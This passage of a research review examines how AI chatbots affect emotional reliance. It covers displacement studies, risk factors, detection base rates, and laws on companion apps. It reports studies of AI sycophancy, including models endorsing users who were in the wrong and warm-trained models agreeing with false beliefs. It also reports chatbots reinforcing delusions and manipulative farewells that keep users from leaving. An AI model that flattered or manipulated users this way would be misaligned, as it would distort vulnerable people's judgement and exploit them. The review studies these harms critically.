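The effects that Zhang and colleagues infer from this are very small. Their estimate for displacement multiplies two associations. For intensity of use, it works like this:

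1. People one standard deviation higher in intensity at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.
2. Each standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being.
3. The indirect effect is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02 standard deviations.

The estimates for companionship use and self-disclosure were also about −0.02. A separate calculation of how early use affected later well-being through continued use gave −0.02 to −0.03. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, all of these estimates would be less than half a point.

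Lower in-person contact accounts for only about 30% of the link between use and well-being in Zhang and colleagues' study, if their estimates are taken at face value, although they say it "mainly" explained the link. After they adjusted for in-person time, the remaining association between use and well-being was −0.05 to −0.06, more than twice the size of the indirect association through in-person time. The remaining association was not statistically significant, which makes its size uncertain but does not show that it is zero.

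The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell for anyone. A person whose friends had moved away during the year would have less company, lower well-being and perhaps more reason to chat with an AI. Early use had no significant direct association with later well-being. The negative link was between use and well-being reported in the same survey, so either could have come first.

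Sixty-three percent of the people in the first survey did not complete the second, mainly because many had left the platform Zhang and colleagues used to recruit them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being than those who did not, but had also used the chatbots less intensively, so the second survey may have missed some of the people most absorbed in Character.AI. The researchers corrected for such differences statistically, but the correction is only as good as the information they had about who would drop out.

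The study also had no comparison group of people who did not use AI. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the difference may partly reflect which participants returned for the second survey, and there is no way to know how non-users fared over the same period. The study also can't show whether an hour on Character.AI reduces time with other people more than an hour of video games does.

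Finally, Zhang and colleagues counted hours spent with people in person, which is only one part of displacement. Someone could see friends as often as before but stop telling them anything important. Shi found that personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted whom people preferred to confide in, which suggests this can happen, though the finding concerns stated preferences.

### Displacement or lonely people seeking company

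If chatbots replace time with other people, that time should fall after chatbot use rises, but if lonely people seek out chatbots, it should fall before. Both could also happen, as Folk and Dunn suspect, with lonely people turning to chatbots and becoming lonelier as a result.

Surveys could separate these sequences better if they measured everything every week or two and used records from phones and apps, which don't depend on memory. Researchers could then compare each person's behavior with their own usual level. A shy person who always chats with an AI a lot and sees few friends would no longer count as evidence for displacement. Zhang and colleagues recommend more frequent measurement for similar reasons. But an event such as losing a job could still change both AI use and time with friends at once.

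A trial would be stronger, but it would have to allow much more use than earlier trials did. Five minutes a day for 28 days is less than two and a half hours in total, too little to displace much time with other people. Researchers could recruit people who do not yet have an AI companion and randomly give some of them a free subscription for a year, others free access to a solitary game, and the rest nothing until the year is over. Participants would use the products as much or as little as they liked. The researchers would compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who soon lost interest, because comparing only the keen users would repeat the problem in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

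The game group serves as a comparison because almost any evening activity at home takes time from friends. If the companion and game groups both saw less of other people, the cause would be screen time in general. If only the companion group saw less of other people or stopped confiding in them, the case that AI displaces human contact would be much stronger.

Researchers could also run a trial with heavy users who volunteer because they already want to cut down, randomly choosing when each one starts. If the chatbot had been replacing time with other people, those who started early should see more of others than those still waiting. If they instead became lonelier without seeing more of others, the chatbot was probably easing loneliness it had not caused. A short trial could miss slow changes, since someone who has neglected friends for two years may need months to rebuild those friendships.

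Time diaries would help in any of these designs, because the effect of a chat depends on what it replaces. An hour with an AI companion may replace sleep or worry at three in the morning, or dinner with a friend at seven in the evening.

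## Who is most at risk, and how reliably they can be identified

Averages can hide serious effects on a few users, so researchers have proposed factors that might identify the people most at risk of harm: attachment anxiety, loneliness, adolescence, delusional thinking and acute distress.

Each factor could predict that someone will turn to a chatbot for comfort, become attached to it, or come to harm. Most studies measure only the first of these outcomes. A student who asks ChatGPT for advice after every argument with her flatmate may feel no bond with it and may benefit from the advice.

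### Attachment anxiety

People high in attachment anxiety look for reassurance, and a chatbot can give it at any hour without losing patience. *Enhancing customer satisfaction with chatbots* (Xu, Zhang and Deng, 2022) reports two experiments in which a warm, chatty style satisfied customers high in attachment anxiety more than a purely task-focused one, but made no difference to those low in it. Satisfaction with a shop's chatbot differs greatly from attachment, but the result suggests why warmth might matter more to some people than to others.

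*Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best study of a general-purpose assistant. It surveyed 168 regular ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 about their experiences with ChatGPT and measured their attachment styles with a standard questionnaire. Attachment anxiety correlated at .40 with emotional engagement, a score based on finding it easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people, feeling relief afterwards and feeling understood. That corresponds to about 16% of the variation in emotional engagement. More anxious users also trusted ChatGPT's information more and were more likely to say it had changed how they wrote or learned.

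However, they did not send more messages (*r* = .05), so a company that looked only for heavy users would not find them. They were also not reliably more worried about relying on ChatGPT. They may have been no more dependent than others, or they may not have noticed that they were. The study measured this worry with a single statement about relying on ChatGPT "for tasks", and it did not measure harm.

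Avoidance is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that users who were more avoidant trusted ChatGPT less and were no more emotionally engaged with it than others. But *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) describes avoidant students who took their feelings to ChatGPT to avoid showing them to a partner. One called it a "crutch" that spared them from being vulnerable with another person. Secure students described it more as a tool for sorting out their thoughts, which they used alongside the people they already relied on.

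Lin and Hou interviewed only seven undergraduates, all in romantic relationships, who chose their own attachment style after hearing a short explanation. Three said they were avoidant, three secure and one a mixture, so the study provides no evidence about anxious attachment. It suggests that an avoidant person could use a chatbot to keep others at a distance without feeling close to it. A questionnaire about emotional engagement might miss this kind of use.

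Attachment anxiety predicts emotional use fairly well. Some evidence suggests it also predicts attachment, since Wang and colleagues cite a study in which anxious people were more likely to have an emotional bond with Replika. There is little evidence on whether it predicts harm. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, people who tended to become attached to others ended up lonelier, but this might have happened without a chatbot.

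### Loneliness and isolation

Someone with little company has more reason to talk to a chatbot and fewer people who might notice if the habit became a problem. In Folk and Dunn's year-long survey, feeling less connected predicted later chatbot use, which supports the first point. Using AI can also make people lonelier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 on a standardised scale). Most had used AI mainly for practical tasks, so an assistant can reduce people's contact with others even if they don't treat it as a companion.

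Loneliness may be a poor guide to which users become dependent. The Rithm Project, an American nonprofit, surveyed 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 for a report published in March 2026. KEYT's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* quotes Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on the report, as saying that loneliness and number of friends "barely predict" dependent use. Better predictors were feeling like a burden to others, feeling unable to be oneself and feeling that there was no one to turn to.

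Two groups in the survey used AI for emotional support and said they had plenty of friends. "Social processors" used it alongside those friends, while "private processors" used it instead because they felt they couldn't bring their problems to anyone. Fisher reports in *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* that private processors were more than twice as likely to feel an urge to use AI more and more.

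This would explain why counting someone's friends reveals so little. But the news report gives no figures for how well each feeling predicted dependence, and having "no one to turn to" is almost a reason to use a chatbot, so some of the link may be true almost by definition. Young people from low-income households were also more likely than those from high-income households to feel lonely (21% against 6%) and to feel like a burden (57% against 42%), yet they were much less likely than others to use AI at all, which complicates the explanation.

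### Adolescence

Teenagers care a great deal about what their peers think, so a listener that doesn't gossip is attractive to them. They are also still learning to handle conflict and rejection, and the Rithm researchers worry that those who take such problems to AI will get less practice.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, and those with online-only friends were more likely to use it for companionship. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people seek out AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. About 93% of the sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of those who used AI as a companion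 must have had one too.

Other surveys give lower figures because their questions are narrower. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Pew finding that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

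None of these surveys shows that teenagers are more likely than adults to become attached or be harmed. In the RAND survey, people aged 18 to 21 were more likely than younger teenagers to have used chatbots in this way. The best-known lawsuits concern minors, including the 14-year-old Character.AI user who died by suicide, but lawsuits don't show how common such harm is in any age group. The case for treating minors as at risk rests more on how severe the harm could be and on society's duty to protect children than on a measured difference in risk.

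### Delusional thinking

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly in spite of strong evidence against it. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a chatbot's agreement can strengthen such a belief through a loop:

1. A user mentions a suspicion, for example that colleagues are plotting against him.
2. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats the suspicion as reasonable and elaborates on it.
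3. The user takes this as confirmation from a well-informed outsider and becomes more certain.
4. His next message expresses that certainty. Because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, it now agrees more strongly.

The paper's title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The loop between user and chatbot could also strengthen the user's belief that the chatbot cares about him. If he then withdraws from other people, he loses those most likely to question his suspicion. People with psychosis may be especially vulnerable, because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

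To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. They varied how paranoid the simulated users were and gave the chatbots six styles of response, from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. Paranoia in either party's messages increased paranoia in the other's. This shows that the text of a conversation can escalate in the way they describe, but not that people's beliefs do, since no human took part and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia.

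The evidence from real patients is mostly case reports. Two of the paper's authors have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, also cite case reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions, but say that these do not establish AI as an independent cause of mental illness. A case report can show that a patient's delusion developed during long conversations with a chatbot, but not how often this happens or whether the patient would have become ill anyway.

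The closest figure to a rate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure counts symptoms whatever their cause, so it includes people who had psychosis long before chatbots existed and now use them. To estimate how many cases chatbots cause or worsen, researchers would have to follow users and similar non-users over time and compare the two groups.

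### Acute distress

A crisis can lead people to confide in a chatbot when they normally would not. According to the article KEYT carried, nearly all of the Rithm Project's respondents reported that a particular crisis, such as a fight with a best friend, made them turn to AI. In the RAND survey, young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots for advice about their feelings.

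Distress therefore predicts use, but that use could help or harm. Hudon and colleagues describe a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which a small subgroup said it had interrupted suicidal thoughts. They also note that general-purpose models sometimes respond to suicidal crises in ways that depart from established prevention principles. Of the young people in the RAND survey who had used chatbots for such advice, 92% found it at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers point out that this may reflect flattery more than good guidance.

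Sixty-three percent of these users had told nobody about it, so there might be no one to correct a chatbot's bad advice. Distress also changes faster than the other factors. Someone may be at risk in the week after a break-up but not a month later, so a permanent label would soon be wrong.

### How many users show signs of emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". The company distinguishes this from healthy engagement by looking for concerning patterns, such as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The same share of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and some people may be in both groups.

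Platformer calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was 1.2 million people. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the same share of those would be about 1.35 million. The share may have changed, because OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, a model many users mourned. The company also warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. A weekly figure also misses people who show such signs only in other weeks, so the share over a year could be much higher.

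Broader definitions give far larger numbers. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have some significant emotional or social tie with AI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of 114 conversation histories donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika.

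Nguyen and colleagues' figure is so high partly because they studied companion apps, and partly because their list of 14 behaviours includes telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a genuine companion. Those two were by far the most common. They recorded only five instances of users saying they no longer needed to talk to others, and one of compulsively returning to the chatbot. The behaviours were also very unevenly spread, and five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any of them.

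The study coded harm separately and found it in 12 of the 114 histories, or 10.5%. This category ranges from one divorce to a user's anger at a chatbot's reply. It also includes dependency, which overlaps with "emotional dependence" on the study's list of behaviours, so part of the reported association between overreliance and harm comes from how the two were defined.

### Asking users, estimating age and reading conversations

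The simplest way to find at-risk users is to ask them. Chen and colleagues' inventory, for example, includes the statement "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI". Questionnaires respect privacy, since users decide what to reveal, but they depend on users' honesty and self-knowledge. Lin and Hou cite a study in which 92.9% of participants showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs, while only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The gap may partly reflect a loose definition of companionship, since a user can be chatty without wanting a companion.

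A clinician can ask more searching questions. Hudon and colleagues' AWARE framework suggests topics: how and why a patient uses AI, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. Hudon and colleagues say that AWARE is not a screening tool, and it can only help people who are already seeing a clinician.

Age is only one risk factor, so even a perfect age estimate would select millions of teenagers who use chatbots without trouble and leave out every at-risk adult. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that OpenAI has introduced a system to identify children automatically, but gives no accuracy figures. The model in the study of teenagers' Reddit posts missed about a quarter of the teenage posts it should have found, which gives a rough idea of the difficulty.

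Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, can search for signs of reliance in the conversations themselves. Nguyen and colleagues had people label each message in the donated histories, then tested whether three openly available language models could reproduce the labels. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met their standard. No set-up found any instance of the other two, compulsive return and no longer needing other people, which are arguably among the most worrying. These two were also the rarest, so the test included few examples of them.

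These labels record what annotators saw in a conversation, and nobody checked what later happened to the users. A classifier that matched them perfectly would only detect reliance-like behaviour, which may or may not lead to harm. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team working on a further problem, how to find the right moment to intervene. Early signs are hard to recognise because unhealthy attachments can grow gradually through exchanges that each look harmless. The team is studying court documents and simulated users, partly because real conversations are private.

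### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 users, of whom 2% are at risk. Its detector flags 80% of those at risk and 5% of everyone else.

1. There are 20,000 at-risk users. The detector finds 16,000 and misses 4,000.
2. There are 980,000 other users. The detector wrongly flags 5% of them, or 49,000.
3. It flags 65,000 people in total, and 16,000 ÷ 65,000 is about 25%.

Only about one in four users the detector flags is at risk, even though it correctly classifies about 95% of the users who are not. Users who are not at risk are so numerous that a small error rate produces more wrong flags than there are at-risk users.

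A larger share of flags are wrong when the condition is rarer. If 0.15% of users were at risk, the share in which OpenAI saw heightened attachment, the same detector would correctly flag 1,200 people and wrongly flag almost 50,000, so about one flag in 43 would be right. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

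A second check on the people already flagged can help a great deal. Suppose it also keeps 80% of the at-risk users who reach it. It might wrongly keep only 5% of the flagged users who are not at risk if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check, but 30% if it makes many of the same mistakes.

| | At-risk users | Other users | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,000 | 980,000 | – |
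| Flagged by the first check | 16,000 | 49,000 | 25% |
| Still flagged after an independent second check | 12,800 | 2,450 | 84% |
| Still flagged after a second check with similar mistakes | 12,800 | 14,700 | 47% |

Two classifiers that read the same messages would probably make similar mistakes. For example, a sad short story written in the first person could mislead both. Asking the user a few questions, or having a trained person do a review, would draw on different information, though human judgement varies too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

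The second check misses another 3,200 at-risk users and can't recover the 4,000 the first one missed. A company could catch more of them by making the first check more sensitive, but it would then have to examine many more people. How many mistakes are acceptable depends on what happens to flagged users and whether it is fair to treat them differently at all.

The same arithmetic applies to the classifiers that Nguyen and colleagues tested, as they warn. In their tests, one message in five showed the behaviour being detected, but only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full set showed emotional dependence on the AI. The best classifier for this behaviour scored 0.78 on a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found. If both shares were 0.78, it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the other test messages. At the same rates, it would make about 139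 correct flags and 690 wrong ones across all 12,726 messages, so about one flag in six would be right. The real result might be better, because the researchers deliberately chose messages showing similar behaviours for half of the comparison set.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to recurring and combined signs instead of single messages. This would work somewhat like a repeated check, since one sad remark is far more common than fifty in a month. It would also require companies to keep and analyse a long record of what each user had confided.

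### What ordinary messages reveal

Users' wording may reveal their attachment style even when they confide nothing. Wang and colleagues analysed 19,930 messages from 105 of their participants and compared the wording with attachment scores. People with more anxious attachment used more emotional words (*r* = .31), more words such as "I" and "me" (.28) and more language about the future (.28). Avoidance was not reliably linked to wording.

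Most of the messages had nothing to do with relationships. In a sample of 100 from highly anxious users, 59 asked for technical or homework help and 13 were personal, including "Can you please love me?" Someone who never discusses their feelings with ChatGPT could still leave traces of anxiety in how they ask about an essay, and deleting names and private details would not remove those traces.

Correlations of this size describe groups but are weak evidence about any individual. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 39% of the people in the top quarter for emotional words would also be in the top quarter for anxiety, compared with 25% by chance. But a company could combine many such clues over years of messages. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which language models inferred psychological traits from short texts more accurately than human judges did.

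A company that could identify anxious users to protect them could also use that ability to profit from them. Wang and colleagues imagine an assistant that puts up a paywall just when a user seems most in need of reassurance, though they do not report that any company does this. They suggest that regulators consider banning commercial uses of profiles that identify anxious users, and that any company building such profiles should clearly tell users, show them their classification and let them correct mistakes.

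## Ways to limit attunement cues, and what is known of their effects

A company that can't reliably tell which users are at risk can still change its product for everyone, or for everyone under 18. Some governments now require such changes. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that 12 US states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026. Research has lagged behind, so the best evidence on most of these changes comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

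### The main laws

New York has two laws on AI companions. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (State of New York, 2025) covers users of any age. The other covers users under 18, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, as ABC News reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

California also has two laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The second is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. China has national rules for services that simulate a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) summarises them article by article in *China Introduces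 Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

| Law | Status | Users covered | Main rules on emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | In force since 5 November 2025 | All ages | Not-human notices, referral to crisis services |
| California, SB 243 | Signed 13 October 2025, amended in 2026 | All ages, with extra rules for minors | Not-human and break reminders, referral to crisis services |
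| China, interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | All ages, with extra rules for minors and older people | No inducing dependence, no obstructing exit, reminders of time spent |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Under 18 | Time limits, alerts to parents, independent audits |
| New York, second law | In force from 1 January 2027 | Under 18 | Twelve categories of banned features |

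SB 1119 amends the section that sets out most of SB 243's duties, according to the bill's title in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). In an August draft, the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, that section no longer includes the reminders for minors, and a new chapter on children's safety follows it. SB 243's three-hourly reminder may therefore have been removed.

Not all of these laws cover general-purpose assistants. China's rules exclude question-answering services and work assistants. New York's first law exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. It also defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered, so on a plain reading, a company could avoid the duty to show notices by removing one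 attunement cue, the unprompted questions. California's SB 243 is broader and covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, unless people use it only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

New York can seek penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of its second law. China caps fines at about $30,000, even when a violation endangers someone's life, but its regulators can also shut a service down.

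### Lower warmth

A company can make its model less warm by training or instructing it to reassure less, validate feelings less often and sound less familiar. None of the five laws sets a level of warmth, and companies have often wanted warmer models. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) quotes the words "empathetic" and "engaging" from the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guidelines for its models. It also quotes Anthropic's 2024 account of Claude's character, which refers to a "warm relationship" with users.

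Kirk's month-long trial is the most direct test of how reducing a chatbot's warmth affects attachment. People felt less attached to the colder chatbots, though they gradually came to like them more, and their mental health was no worse. But a small reduction in warmth could strengthen attachment, because bonds were strongest at moderate warmth.

Lower warmth may also make answers more accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o make 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

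The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4. The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The loss was substantial, since the original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user felt down or a wrong answer that the user believed.

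| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warmth therefore reduced accuracy more when the user was sad, which is also when someone is likely to want a warm reply. In one of the paper's examples, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agreement.

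The extra errors don't seem to come from training itself. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates changed by anywhere from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on one, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar effect, but a smaller and less consistent one.

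The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the instructions for the rewriting. They specified empathy, reassurance, validation and a style like "speaking directly to a trusted friend", but not invented feelings or experiences. A company that removed only an assistant's claims to have feelings or experiences could therefore still have the accuracy problem. Because the instructions combined several attunement cues with a familiar style, the study can't show which of them reduced accuracy.

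The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that wrong answers harmed anyone. The models date from 2024, and the questions had checkable answers, unlike most requests for personal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also say that a better training method might preserve both warmth and accuracy, perhaps by using examples of therapists who disagree kindly. Ainsworth's most sensitive mothers did something similar when they acknowledged a child's wish and tactfully refused it. It is not yet known whether models can learn to do this reliably.

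### Less flattery

A chatbot's tone can vary independently of whether it flatters the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested tone and flattery separately. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writers of 2,000 Reddit posts about half the time, even though the posts' readers had judged those writers to be in the wrong.

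In one experiment, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. People who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

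Another experiment varied tone as well. In it, 804 people each imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that was either endorsing or critical, and either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike. Endorsement made people feel about two points more in the right. Tone had no significant effect on this or on their willingness to make amends. Another 801 people read neutral replies that the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. They trusted the "AI" replies less, but those replies influenced their judgement just as much.

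Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style is unlikely to help, which doesn't contradict Ibrahim's result. Ibrahim trained models to write more warmly, and they then agreed with more false statements. Cheng kept the endorsement the same and changed only the wording around it. Together, the studies suggest that training for warmth can make a model more agreeable, and that the agreement distorts users' judgement more than the friendly tone does, so a cooler tone with the same agreement would fix very little of this problem.

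Despite the word "dependence" in its title, Cheng's study measured trust and people's intention to return, not whether anyone lost control over their use. The study also had no neutral comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference may therefore come partly from critical replies making people doubt themselves and partly from flattery making them more certain.

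New York's second law bans flattery and sycophancy towards minors, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. China's rules forbid "excessively catering to users" of any age. Companies have some reason to act without a law, since obvious flattery can embarrass them. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. But users in Cheng's experiments rated flattering replies higher, so a company that removes flattery may lose users to one that keeps it.

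### No claims of feelings or lived experience

Under this measure, an assistant could still answer "that sounds frustrating" but not "I get nervous before interviews too". New York's second law comes closest to requiring this measure. For users under 18, the law bars replies that suggest the AI is human, mislead users about its lack of sentience, or imply a relationship between it and them. It also bars emotional appeals and replies presented as the AI's personal opinions.

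No known trial has removed only these claims. Indirect evidence suggests that removing them would weaken bonds somewhat, since students in Kleinert's study felt closer to partners who disclosed more, and Banks and Li's participants bonded more with a companion described as having emotions. Perceived support may fall only slightly, because models already get high empathy ratings without such claims.

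It is harder to decide which replies to prohibit. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for its opinion of a poem they wrote. "The second verse is the strongest" is useful feedback, but it may also be a personal opinion. "I'm sorry you had such a bad day" is ordinary politeness, but taken literally it claims an emotion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

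CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill partly because vague definitions could discourage companies from offering teenagers useful AI. It has an interest in looser rules, but the concern is reasonable because a cautious company might remove every acknowledgement of feeling, including ones that help a distressed teenager keep talking.

### No guilt or neediness at goodbye

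One limit would be for the app to simply say goodbye back when a user says goodbye. China's rules, the most specific on this, require providers to offer easy ways to leave, stop promptly when the user asks, and not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. New York's ban on emotional appeals to minors should cover pleas such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", and California's SB 1119 bars emotionally manipulative behaviour towards children, according to Gluck.

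In a randomised experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that people left sooner after a neutral farewell than after a manipulative one. But the experiment measured how many minutes people stayed after a single goodbye, and nobody has shown that neutral farewells reduce dependence over months.

The wording of a ban also matters, because the most effective farewell in the experiment, the promise to say "one more thing", expresses no need. A rule against emotional appeals might not cover it, but China's rule against obstructing exit probably would. The main risk of a ban is that an abrupt ending feels cold to someone who is upset, but a neutral farewell can still be polite.

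### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

New York's first law requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. It must appear at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice need not appear more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. SB 243 required a similar notice every three hours for users the company knew to be minors, and requires a notice for anyone the chatbot might otherwise mislead. In China, providers must tell all users that they are dealing with AI and show pop-up reminders to those who seem excessively dependent.

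Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, think such reminders may be useless or even harmful. They set out their case in February 2026 in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, a paper covered in The Independent's *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI*. It is an opinion paper and reports no new experiment. The argument, as summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and by Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, runs as follows:

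1. People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion isn't human, and they become attached anyway.
2. Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. A reminder could encourage them to reveal more, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.
3. Some users are already sad that their companion is artificial. For someone isolated, a reminder "may backfire by making them feel even more alone", as Laestadius puts it.
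4. In the worst case, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who longs to join the chatbot in its own reality.

The evidence for the first step is good, and Cao's interviews are consistent with it. However, this shows only that knowledge doesn't prevent attachment. Knowledge may still weaken attachment, and the experiments on labels suggest that it does so modestly. But those experiments set people's beliefs before the first message, so they can't show how repeated reminders affect someone who has used a companion for a year.

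The second step is hard to reconcile with the first, because if users already know that they are talking to a machine, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide. It could still bring the fact to mind at the right moment, but the students in Kleinert's study wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI.

The third step is plausible and draws on research into a "bittersweet paradox", in which users get support from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. It is not known whether a notice makes this sadness worse. The last step rests largely on a message left by one young person who died. A single case can justify caution about wording, but it isn't enough to estimate the size of the risk.

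The content of the reminder may also matter. As enacted, State of New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, although Campos-Castillo describes the notice as also saying that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". Most users already know that the chatbot is not human, but some are less sure whether it can feel, and Banks and Li's small experiment suggests that this belief affects the bond. A notice about feelings might therefore reduce attachment more, but it might also hurt users more.

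Reminders shown every three hours would rarely appear in ordinary use. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, no participant averaged more than 28 minutes a day. Someone in New York with that level of use would see the notice only at the start of the day. Heavier users would get a reminder every three hours, whatever they were discussing. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to show reminders and when to pause them, since a notice is probably less harmful in a chat about homework than in one about loneliness.

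They don't argue against all reminders, and they call testing a priority. A useful trial would recruit people who already have AI companions and randomly vary the wording and timing of the reminders. It would need to measure distress soon after each reminder and dependence some months later, because both sides could be right: a reminder might hurt at first and help later.

### Breaks and time limits

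A break reminder leaves the decision to the user, while a time limit ends the session. SB 243 required companies to remind minors to take a break, but only "by default", which suggests that a company could let them turn the reminder off. SB 1119 imposes time limits on minors' use. China requires time limits in a special mode for minors. It also requires a reminder of time spent, after every two hours of continuous use, for users who show signs of excessive dependence.

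No known trial has tested either measure on users of companion apps. The nearest evidence is Zhao's experiment, in which two weeks without AI assistants made people slightly less lonely, but that is very different from a daily limit on a companion.

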